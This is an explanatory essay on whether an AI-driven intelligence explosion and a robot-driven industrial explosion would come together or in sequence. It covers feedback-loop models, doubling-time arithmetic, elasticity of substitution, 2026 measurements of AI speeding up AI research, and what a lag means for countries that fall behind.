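# Would rapid AI progress and industrial transformation come together or in sequence, and could latecomers catch up?

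## What does it mean for rapid AI progress and industrial transformation to come together or in sequence?

Researchers who study the economics of advanced AI distinguish two accelerations it might cause. In an intelligence explosion, AI improves faster and faster because AI does the work of improving AI. In an industrial explosion, physical production grows very fast because automated factories and robots build more of themselves. Both remain conjectures in their full form. Both depend on AI that can do nearly all the relevant human work, and the second also needs capable robots. If the two came years apart, countries and firms that trail in AI might have time to catch up before the factories multiplied. But if they came at the same time, a delay of a few months could leave a follower with a small fraction of the leader's output.

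The question took its present shape in 2025 at Forethought, an Oxford institute that studies the effects of AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) described how an intelligence explosion could lead to an industrial one, and Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) argued that the industrial explosion would start later and at first run more slowly. Tom Davidson, also of Forethought, then asked in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether the leading country in AI could come to produce almost all of the world's output without attacking anyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario AI 2027, replied in the comments under the piece on the forum LessWrong. Much of their disagreement was about timing. Davidson thought AI progress might level off with many years of industrial growth still to come, and Kokotajlo doubted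 it.

### The two processes

The intelligence explosion would begin in data centres. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimates in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that fewer than 10,000 people work on frontier AI research. If AI could do the work of a mid-level engineer, existing data centres could supply the equivalent of millions of them. These digital researchers would look for better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more digital researchers, and more capable ones. With a fixed stock of chips, this loop speeds up only if doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. If it does, the result is a software intelligence explosion. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Davidson that such a loop would most likely fit three years of AI progress into one, and possibly as many as ten. At recent rates of efficiency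 gain, three years' progress would turn 10 million digital workers into about 270 million, while daily life outside the data centres might change little during that year.

AI at this level is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost, but definitions vary. MacAskill and Moorhouse require performance above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Davidson, in his essay on outgrowing the world, counts the automation of physical labour as part of the transition to AGI. His wider definition rules out some orderings from the start, because the transition cannot be complete until robots can do factory work, while the cognitive definition leaves the order open.

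An industrial explosion would be much more visible. MacAskill and Moorhouse picture an industrial base that extracts its own materials, makes parts, assembles robots, and builds new factories and power plants. Forethought expects something like an array of machines across many factories that make parts for each other and together reproduce the whole array, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Car makers produce about 90 million cars a year, and 80,000 Hours thinks their plants, once converted, might produce between 100 million and one billion human-sized robots a year.

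Factories do not multiply like this today because machines and workers are complements, meaning that a shortage of one makes the other less useful. A firm that doubles its machines but keeps the same staff gets much less than double the output. If it could build workers as well as machines, it could double both and produce about twice as much.

The two explosions also complement each other. Even a billion brilliant designs are worth little without factories to make the products, and 80,000 Hours suggests that without robots, demand for more AI would eventually disappear, perhaps once everyone has the equivalent of a hundred PhDs checking every small decision. AI, in turn, needs compute, the computing power used to train and run it. Compute requires factory-made hardware and electricity, and an industrial explosion would supply more of both.

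The start of the industrial process is hard to date. In the first stage of Forethought's account, AI raises the output of workers and their firms by directing the workers, for instance through phones that film what they do and give them advice in real time. This stage involves no new robots and needs only cognitive advances, so it could follow soon after AGI. But there is a limit to how efficiently people can work, so the gains eventually run out. Sustained explosive growth can't begin until there are machines that build more machines.

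### Doubling times

Most of the argument about speed uses doubling time, which is how long a growing quantity takes to double. A quantity growing 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and one growing 30% a year doubles in about 2.6 years.

Under exponential growth, the doubling time stays constant. Davidson notes that countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years in recent history. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same constant rate, it stays eight times as large.

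Superexponential growth is growth whose rate itself rises, so that doubling times shorten. Davidson illustrates it with a hyperbola,

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment works out as k times current output, so the larger economy always grows faster, and the eight-to-one ratio widens even though both countries obey the same equation. Taken literally, output becomes infinite at time 1/(kY₀). The curve can therefore describe only a stretch of history, before land, energy or something else runs short.

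The time the world economy takes to double has shortened before. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, reproduces estimates based on work by the economist Robin Hanson. They put the doubling time at 230,000 years among hunters, 860 years under farming, 58 years in the age of science and commerce, and 15 years since the early twentieth century.

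### Starting first, running faster, levelling off

People who ask whether AI or industry "comes first" may be asking which starts first, which moves faster, or whether AI progress will level off before industrial growth is far advanced. Forethought answers the first two questions by arguing that AI starts earlier, because cognitive tasks are easier to automate, and initially moves faster. Those answers don't settle the third question, which matters most to latecomers.

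For example, suppose AI begins to accelerate in year zero, and the stock of self-building factories doubles every year from the end of year one. If AI progress levels off at the end of year one, the stock has not doubled by then. If AI progress continues until the end of year five, the stock doubles four times, to sixteen times its original size, while AI is still improving rapidly. The first case is a sequence and the second an overlap, even though AI has the same head start and the factories grow at the same rate in both.

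Published summaries can leave this unclear. 80,000 Hours describes the path in AI 2027 as steady progress, then an intelligence explosion of three to twelve months, then an accelerating industrial explosion, which a reader could take for a sequence. Yet Kokotajlo, in the exchange with Davidson, expected the two explosions to "overlap / blur into each other somewhat". Both descriptions can be right if "then" marks only when each process begins.

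AI progress has "levelled off" when it has slowed enough that a system six months behind the best one is nearly as useful for designing and running factories, even if AI is still improving. The catch-up window is the period when followers have AI close to the leader's and most industrial growth is still to come. There is no agreed threshold for "close" or "most", so the line between sequence and overlap is blurry, and some scenarios could fall near it.

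### Four patterns

In the pure sequence, AI progress levels off before industry accelerates. Digital researchers exhaust the easy improvements in algorithms within a year or so, rivals reach roughly the same level, and robots then take many years to multiply. Davidson comes closest to holding this view. He told Kokotajlo that once the software explosion fizzled out, a country like Germany would have access to about equally good AI and might have years to use it. He presented this as a serious possibility, but was quite uncertain about how fast the factories would grow.

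A staggered overlap begins the same way, but industrial growth becomes fast while AI is still improving rapidly. Aschenbrenner expects explosive progress to start in AI research and then broaden into robotics, other sciences and manufacturing. He expects robotics to delay this by at most a few years, because he sees it as mainly a problem of machine-learning algorithms, which automated AI researchers would be good at solving. AI progress could level off within those few years, so his timetable fits an overlap best if the AI explosion is long or the delay is short.

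Under mutual dependence, AI progress and industrial growth drive each other, so AI never races ahead alone. Better AI earns more revenue, the revenue pays for chips, power stations and eventually robots, and the extra compute makes AI better. 80,000 Hours gives the GATE model, built by the research group Epoch AI, as the example of this view, and describes all the explosions in it as accelerating gradually over five to 20 years. Algorithms matter much less in this view than chips and robots. As in an overlap, everything rises together, but slowly enough for other countries to see it coming.

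The last pattern is slow diffusion over decades. Diffusion is the spread of a technology to users and producers who did not invent it. Use can spread long before the ability to produce does, so a German factory may run on American AI for years without anyone in Germany being able to build such a system. AI might become extremely capable at mathematics and programming while regulation, old equipment and the many tasks it still cannot do keep the wider economy near its usual pace. Most economists are closest to this position because, as Davidson acknowledges, they do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly. The match is loose, since their view concerns growth and not adoption as such. Their view also rests partly on a different premise about what AI could do. 80,000 Hours argues that economists usually model AI as a tool that complements human workers, and that explosive growth becomes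 hard to avoid in the same models if they include a robot able to replace workers.

### What a lag costs

The order of events matters to followers because a fixed delay costs more when output is growing faster. Let L be the follower's lag, D the doubling time of output, and suppose the follower travels the same path as the leader, L later. The leader's output today is then what the follower's will be after a further time L, in which output doubles L/D times. So the output gap, the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's, is

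gap = 2^(L/D).

A leader six months ahead of a follower produces about 2% more if output doubles every 20 years, a difference that is hard to measure, but 64 times as much if output doubles every month.

| Doubling time | Gap for a one-month lag | Gap for a six-month lag | Gap for a two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.003 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| 1 year | 1.06 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 4 | 256 |
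| 1 month | 2 | 64 | about 17 million |

The bottom right-hand figure is absurd for a leader confined to Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that humans produce energy equal to roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If energy use rose in step with output, about 13 doublings would use all of that sunlight, and two years of monthly doublings would require 24. The leader would stop growing long before the gap reached the millions, and a follower still on the same path would catch up after a time L. Large gaps under this formula are therefore temporary, unless the leader uses that time to make them permanent.

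The assumption that the follower travels the same path later can be wrong in either direction. Copying is easier than inventing, so a follower may move faster than the leader did at the same stage. Davidson points out that Japan and China did so in the twentieth century. A leader that withholds its technology or buys up scarce inputs may slow the follower down. The formula also assumes that the two economies differ only in timing. A country six months behind in AI but with more factories and more skilled workers might not be behind in output.

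The choice of D can also mislead. Forethought tentatively estimates that robots would at first double in number about once a year, but that figure describes only the automated part of the economy. If automated production is 1% of output and doubles in a year, it adds only about one percentage point to that year's growth. It would need about seven doublings to exceed the rest of the economy. In the early years, a follower six months behind would therefore have about 30% fewer robots than the leader but almost the same total output. Total output is the relevant comparison for living standards, but the number of robots may be the relevant one for military strength or for growth in the following decade.

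The four patterns differ in the doubling time of output, D, while the follower's AI is behind. In a sequence, output doubles only every couple of decades during the AI lag, so being six months behind lowers the follower's output by about 2%, and the lag may no longer matter much by the time doubling times shorten. In an overlap, output doubles in a year or less during the lag, so the same six months produces a much larger gap. Mutual dependence falls between these two, with the gap from a given lag growing over the whole five to 20 years. Under slow diffusion, a lag of months has a trivial effect throughout, but lags in adoption can run to decades, and a country 30 years behind in an economy that doubles every 20 years produces only about a third as much as the leader.

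## Could AI capability accelerate before the physical economy does?

AI capability could accelerate before the physical economy only if AI kept improving quickly without much new hardware. If every further improvement needs more chips and electricity, the growth of the industries that supply them would limit AI progress before long. Researchers still disagree about how much AI progress depends on new hardware, and AI companies began to release much of the relevant data only in 2026.

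### Three feedback loops

In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguished three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI develops better training methods, synthetic data and ways of using a finished model, which make the next AI more capable. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. In the chip production loop, robots also do the physical work, from mining raw materials to building and running chip factories.

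Each loop includes a delay. Training a new frontier model takes about three months, though adjusting an existing one is much quicker. Once factories receive a better chip design, they need many months to produce a useful number of chips. Building a new chip factory takes years. Forethought expects AI to automate the loops in the same order, partly because AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate training data themselves. Chip research relies more on specialists outside the AI companies, who pass their knowledge from master to apprentice.

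| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months | About 50% | About 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Many months | About 65% | About 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years | About 80% | About 10⁵ times on Earth |

The last column measures effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it. The software figure is based on a guess that training the first AI as good as top human experts will take 10²⁹ operations, while a human brain learns with about 10²⁴. Matching the brain's efficiency would give a factor of 10⁵, and the three researchers guess that another factor of 10⁷ might be possible. The chip technology figure assumes that chips approach a physical limit on the energy efficiency of ordinary computing. Present methods of making chips probably allow only a factor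 of 100. If recent trends hold, software improvements alone could produce about four more jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. All of these numbers are very rough, and the odds of acceleration don't account for regulation or war.

The quickest loop is also the least certain to sustain itself. Chip production is slow, but once robots can build more robots, only serious resource shortages would stop it from growing. Forethought estimates about a 90% chance that AI progress would accelerate with all three loops running.

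The same essay describes three scenarios that fit the patterns in the previous section fairly well. In the bumpy scenario, which is a sequence, software multiplies effective compute by about a thousand and then slows, and the chip loops start later and rather slowly. In the rapid scenario, which is closer to an overlap, software multiplies effective compute by a million or more within months, and the resulting technology shortens chip-making delays so much that the chip loops take off before software noticeably slows. In the gradual scenario, software and chip design are too weak by themselves, so AI accelerates only as chip factories multiply, starting at about the pace of 2020 to 2024. A very strong software loop therefore doesn't guarantee a long gap between the two explosions, and followers get more time if the loop is moderate and fades after a while.

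The loops also favour different countries. A software explosion would run on existing chips, most of which are in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the research group's findings, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The chip technology loop would also favour Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The chip production loop would favour countries that can build industry quickly, which Forethought says include China and Saudi Arabia.

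### When does better software speed itself up?

Whether the software loop accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Let r be the number of doublings of software efficiency that come from each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, twice as many AI researchers can run on the same chips. But the next doubling of efficiency requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one did. With twice the workforce, the time changes by a factor of

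2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. If r = 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. If r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so progress soon becomes very slow. The table shows how long a thousandfold gain, or about ten doublings, would take if the first doubling took one month.

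| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | About 1,500 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 85 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 2.5 months |

I. J. Good, the mathematician who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. The top rows of the table show why it might not. The bottom rows show progress too fast to take literally, since training a single new model currently takes about three months.

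Current estimates of r span nearly the full range of values in the table. Forethought reports a best guess of 1.2 from Davidson and Thomas Houlden, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and estimates from Epoch AI of 0.8 to 3.5 across several kinds of software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gets a value of about 1 from a simple comparison. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, and research inputs, mainly staff and chips for experiments, have also roughly tripled each year. But other estimates cited in the paper put the efficiency gain as high as tenfold a year, which would imply an r of about 2.1 with the same growth in inputs.

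Even an r safely above 1 might not be enough. The formula assumes that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the amount of useful research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to make changes, test them and then make more changes. AI research also has steps that must be done in sequence. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but they don't shorten an experiment in which each calculation depends on the result of the one before.

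In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how fast researchers get better at dividing up work and combining the results. If this ability keeps pace with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual result holds. If it grows more slowly than their number but faster than technology, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it supports only ordinary exponential growth, automation speeds up progress once but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely. Automated researchers might be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share all their notes, but copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied how large these effects are, so I. J. Good's "unquestionably" remains hard to defend even with optimistic values of r.

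### Why robots would start later

Physical work seems likely to lag behind software for reasons that don't depend on r. People who work at computers leave documents, meeting notes and sometimes screen recordings, all of which developers can use to train AI. Gathering similar data about physical work is expensive. Physical work is also more varied than AI research and involves materials and machines that behave less predictably than code.

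Once robots can do the work, Forethought still expects them to improve more slowly than AI. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years. For robots, Forethought guesses a doubling every one to four years. AI can also spread much faster. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI almost as soon as it is trained, but would need years to make millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfect design. Complex factories also take longer to build than AIs take to train.

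I find the case for a later start fairly strong, but we can't infer from it how long the delay would be. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks robotics is mainly a machine learning problem. If he is right, automated researchers might find ways for robots to learn from much less data, which could undermine the argument from data. But that wouldn't shorten the time it takes to build a factory. A later section covers how fast robots would then multiply.

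### The case that AI has to wait for industry

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expect explosive economic growth but doubt that an intelligence explosion would lead it. They worked at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Besiroglu compared the idea to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Mechanical power increased enormously, but growth also depended on changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. He expects very intelligent AI, similarly, to be one of many changes behind future growth.

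Their more specific argument is that AI research depends on computing power, because researchers learn what works by running experiments. Besiroglu noted that conventional software has improved by about 30% a year, close to the pace of hardware, and that progress in AI software sped up when spending on computing power did. Companies with many chips have produced more of the important ideas than universities have. Several of those ideas, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, were ways of getting more out of large numbers of chips. Patel replied, fairly, that two things rising together doesn't show that one causes the other. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if research needed both ideas and chips.

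Besiroglu also thinks AI needs more computing power to gain new abilities. By his count, the computing power used for training grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude over the previous decade, and AI gained a major new ability, such as language or reasoning, with about every three orders of magnitude. He saw room for perhaps three or four more before data centres, power stations and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output. After that, AI could keep scaling up only if the economy grew too.

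Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue more broadly in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that companies with capable AI should earn more by using it for ordinary work than for research. They estimate that research and development accounts for only about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9% annual growth in American labour productivity since 1988. About half of that growth came from giving workers more equipment. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

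They add that research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would suffice for six of the 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and for only one of the five most important. By the time AI could do a researcher's whole job, it could do most other jobs too. So they expect several disruptive waves of ordinary automation before any research explosion, and call the whole process a "general automation explosion".

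Medical science is a poor guide to AI research, though, because AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers. And even if most of AI's value comes from ordinary work, an AI company may still automate its own research first, because that helps it beat its rivals. The need for chips is a more serious obstacle.

In Epoch AI's model of mutual dependence, *GATE* (2025), effective compute determines what share of the economy's tasks AI can do and how many digital workers can do them. Expanding quickly costs more than expanding slowly, which slows the process. Golub, an economist who reviewed the model, praised its distinction between better hardware, which improves only newly installed chips, and better software, which improves the whole stock. This gives software some speed advantage over hardware, even when the two depend on each other.

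*GATE* is useful for showing how investment could link AI and the economy, but its simulations are weak evidence on whether the two would accelerate together or in sequence. The model doesn't separate manual tasks from mental ones, and, as Epoch AI acknowledges, it assumes that AI without a body can replace people at every task. This removes the wait for robots, the main reason to expect industry to lag behind AI. The default settings also produce economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Epoch AI calls extremely unlikely. Optional settings slow the model down, for instance by making investors unsure how much AI will be able to automate.

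### Can better software make up for a shortage of chips?

The dispute about chips depends on how easily researchers can replace experiments with thought. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution between two inputs. If it is below 1, adding more of one input eventually achieves almost nothing unless the other grows too. Nobody has a good estimate for AI research, so Erdil and Barnett use 0.7, an estimate for labour and machinery in American manufacturing. They say an elasticity of 0.7 would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

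Suppose that researchers and computing power start with equal weight in a standard production function with an elasticity of substitution of 0.7. Ten times as many researchers using the same chips would do only about 2.4 times as much effective research, and an unlimited number would do about five times as much. Once research effort stops growing, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as long as the last. This factor is more than 1 for any positive r, so progress slows down.

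The most important reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Besiroglu accepted that running a model as capable as the original GPT-4 had become perhaps a hundred times cheaper. If experiments benefit similarly, a fixed stock of chips can support more of them every time software improves, so both inputs grow together and the elasticity hardly matters.

This works only if small or cheap experiments remain informative. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times a year for small ones. The benefits of some improvements may therefore appear only in large training runs, which stay expensive. In an extreme case, better algorithms would add nothing until there were enough chips to use them. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they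 expected to have more chips every year. If so, they might find different ones when chips were scarce.

Patel offered more direct evidence that ideas can replace a great deal of hardware. Daniel Kokotajlo had asked AI researchers how much progress they would make with one thirtieth of their computing power, and they said about a third as much as usual. Erdil objected that a single researcher with fewer chips still benefits from everyone else's discoveries, so the answer doesn't show what would happen if the whole industry had one thirtieth as much. Patel also noted that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with less computing power. Erdil replied that a shortage of good ideas can hold a company back just as a shortage of chips can.

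The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Epoch AI considers a software explosion unlikely by default but describes the evidence as poor, while Forethought puts the chance that the software loop accelerates at about 50%. Besiroglu told Patel that a software explosion would be quite likely if AGI arrived in 2027, because that would mean AI had needed less hardware than he expected. Much of their disagreement about the order of events is therefore about when AGI will arrive and how many chips it will need.

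A chip shortage also wouldn't immediately limit AI to the growth rate of the whole economy, because AI companies can first take a larger share of what the economy already makes. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If they gained control of all of it, their supply would be three to five times as large without any new factories. AI could therefore depend heavily on hardware and still accelerate for some time before industry did.

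### Measurements from 2026

AI companies now report that AI does a substantial part of their research. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, which is speeding up the work. They add that AI can't yet design its own successor without people, and that reaching that point is not inevitable. Cunningham and colleagues cite two measurements from the piece. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, did better than human researchers 64% of the time in an April 2026 comparison of decisions about AI research, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

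Lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries, and good decisions on a test may not lead to faster research. It is more useful to ask whether better AI speeds up research enough for the process to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough attempt to answer this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises the score by about 4.5 points. With an r of about 1, a 4.5-point gain would have to double research productivity for the process to sustain itself, which is an increase of about 15% per point.

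The actual figure appears to be lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. Anthropic's staff later said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so doubling the efficiency of algorithms would make research only about 1.5 times as productive. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even the top of that range would imply about 4% per point.

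These averages could hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the second half of the 16 points, the return over that half would have been about 17% per point, which is above the threshold. There is no evidence that it happened this way, but the calculation can't rule it out. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. Nobody outside the company knows the starting share, so the current share may still be small.

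In the same economists' model, the effect of better AI on research depends on what share of research spending goes to running AI researchers, and on how well one better AI model can replace many copies of a worse one. Under the more favourable of two older estimates of this substitution, the share would have to reach about half of all research spending before the loop sustained itself, and under the less favourable one, even the entire budget wouldn't be enough. The estimates rely on studies of different tasks and older models, so they may not hold for current systems.

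In METR (2026), a note from the non-profit that tests AI systems, two of the economists later described the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They say they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Nathan Lambert is more sceptical in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, where he predicts that adding AI agents will produce more and more repetition and wasted work. Forecasters surveyed in August 2025 also thought a large acceleration unlikely. The median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, gave 8%.

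Progress can stay fast even if the loop doesn't sustain itself, as long as people keep adding chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing power grows about 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI found that investment in data centres, hardware and networking had already reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share. Five more doublings would take it to about 45%. Better chips would allow computing power to grow faster than spending, but at some point the economy would have to grow too. Local opposition may slow construction before then. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

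So far, AI has changed AI research much more than the rest of the economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This pattern doesn't fit well with Erdil and Barnett's prediction that waves of ordinary automation would come first, but their prediction was about full automation of research, which hasn't happened.

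The gap may also reflect what AI is good at. It learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming, mathematics and making algorithms more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could accelerate at such tasks without becoming much better at work that is harder to check. Even within AI research, some gains may run out quickly. If software already uses half of a chip's capacity, improving it can at most double its speed. An AI explosion limited to checkable tasks would come well before an industrial one, but it might do little to help the leader design robots or run factories.

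## What happens to output if mental work is automated before physical work?

If AI could do nearly all mental work but robots still couldn't do most physical work, output might rise by a fifth or grow many times over, depending on how far extra mental work can make up for a shortage of physical labor. Economists who model automation disagree about this, and so about whether rapid AI progress would show up in growth figures before robots could do most physical work.

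### The task model

Most of the relevant models build on one that Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published in 2019. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025), sets out a simple version. In this version, output requires a large number of tasks, all of them essential. People can do every task, machines can do a share b of them, and automation raises b. Machines count as capital, which an economy can accumulate by reinvesting what it produces, but it can't make more workers that way.

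When machines are plentiful, firms use them wherever they can and move their workers to the remaining tasks. Output is then

Y = [b(K/b)^ρ + (1 − b)(L/(1 − b))^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where K is the amount of capital, L is the number of workers, and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The model sets it below 1, so a shortage of any task holds back the whole economy.

In this model, automation raises output mainly by concentrating workers on fewer tasks. If machines take over half of the tasks that people still do, twice as many workers are available for each remaining task. With abundant capital, output is proportional to (1/(1 − b))^(1/(1 − σ)), so halving the remaining tasks would quadruple output at σ = 0.5. If machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks every year, output grows at a constant rate, so decades of automation are compatible with steady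 growth. But once b reaches 1, machines can do every task involved in making more machines, and the number of workers no longer limits output.

### A two-input example

The effect of automating mental work first is easier to see with only two inputs, mental work C and physical work P. Give them equal weight and start both at 1:

Y = (½C^ρ + ½P^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Output also starts at 1. The table shows what happens to it if mental work increases and physical work stays the same.

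| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the mental work | With 1,000 times | With unlimited mental work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to 2/(1/C + 1/P). As mental work grows without limit, 1/C shrinks to zero, so output can at most double. At an elasticity of 0.2, output can rise by at most about 19%. An elasticity of exactly 1 gives a Cobb-Douglas function, here √(C × P). Output then has no ceiling, and a thousandfold rise in mental work multiplies it by about 32.

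Now suppose mental work doubles every year. At an elasticity of 0.5, output grows by 33% in the first year, 20% in the second and only 3% in the fifth. At 0.2, it grows by 17% in the first year and then almost stops. In the Cobb-Douglas case, it grows by 41% every year.

At low elasticities, then, an AI surge would produce a short burst of growth, which slow adoption could spread out until it was hard to notice. Output would then grow little until robots arrived, because once mental work is abundant, output doubles only when the total physical work done by people and robots doubles. At elasticities close to 1 or higher, output would grow quickly even before robots arrived, and followers would lose more from the start by being behind in AI.

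A low elasticity would also give firms a strong reason to build robots. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited mental work doubles output but quadruples the value of an extra hour of physical work. Trammell and Korinek show that rising wages eventually make even expensive robots profitable, provided that someone can build robots able to do the work. A severe shortage of physical work might therefore end sooner than a mild one.

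The example assumes that office workers don't move into physical jobs. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) instead lets displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. If all the mental workers moved, physical work would double and, with an elasticity of 0.5, output would reach four times its starting level instead of twice. The fourfold figure is probably too high for the first few years, because an accountant would need training to work as an electrician.

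Mental work wouldn't be unlimited either. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats physical machines and the instructions that operate them as complements, much as in the example above, but it also counts the chips that run AI as physical machines. A chip shortage could then limit both mental work and AI research.

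### Which elasticity is realistic?

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks, but the evidence for this value is indirect. It comes from studies of how easily capital replaces labour, including a review that found an average of 0.3 and newer work with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these figures because the figures include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines.

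They also point to computers. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but computers' share of income in American private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as expected with an elasticity below 1.

Erdil and Besiroglu cite a higher range for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, 0.45 to 0.87. Epoch AI's *consequences of automating remote work* goes further and argues that remote and non-remote work probably substitute for each other easily. It estimates that automating all remote work would double the economy in the most conservative case and increase it more than tenfold in an optimistic one. Part of the evidence comes from the pandemic, when people suddenly did many in-person tasks online. That shows some jobs can be done from home, but it is little evidence that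 software can replace physical workers such as plumbers.

None of these estimates measures what happens when mental work becomes a thousand times more plentiful and physical work doesn't. The effect may also change over time. Trammell and Korinek note that the elasticity between energy and other inputs is often far below 1 in the short run but rises significantly over longer periods. Firms with abundant design work might likewise learn to make buildings and products that need less physical labour. A low elasticity between mental and physical work therefore seems more plausible for the first few years than for several decades.

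### Weak links in American data

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". They applied the task model to American private business from 1950 to 2023, to agriculture, and to four industries from 1987 to 2017, including computers and software. Official statistics don't record when machines took over each task, so Jones and Tonetti had OpenAI's Deep Research list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one. By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

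Productivity, measured as output for a given amount of labour and capital, grew by 1.2% a year over the period. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If machines had improved just as quickly but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, productivity growth would have been at least 87% lower.

The 87% figure is quite sensitive to its assumptions. It falls to 57% with an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134% with an elasticity of 0.5. At 134%, productivity would have shrunk without new automation. If automation was really half as fast as the AI tool estimated, machines may have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. They describe the paper as preliminary and plan to repeat the ratings many times.

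They then ask what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

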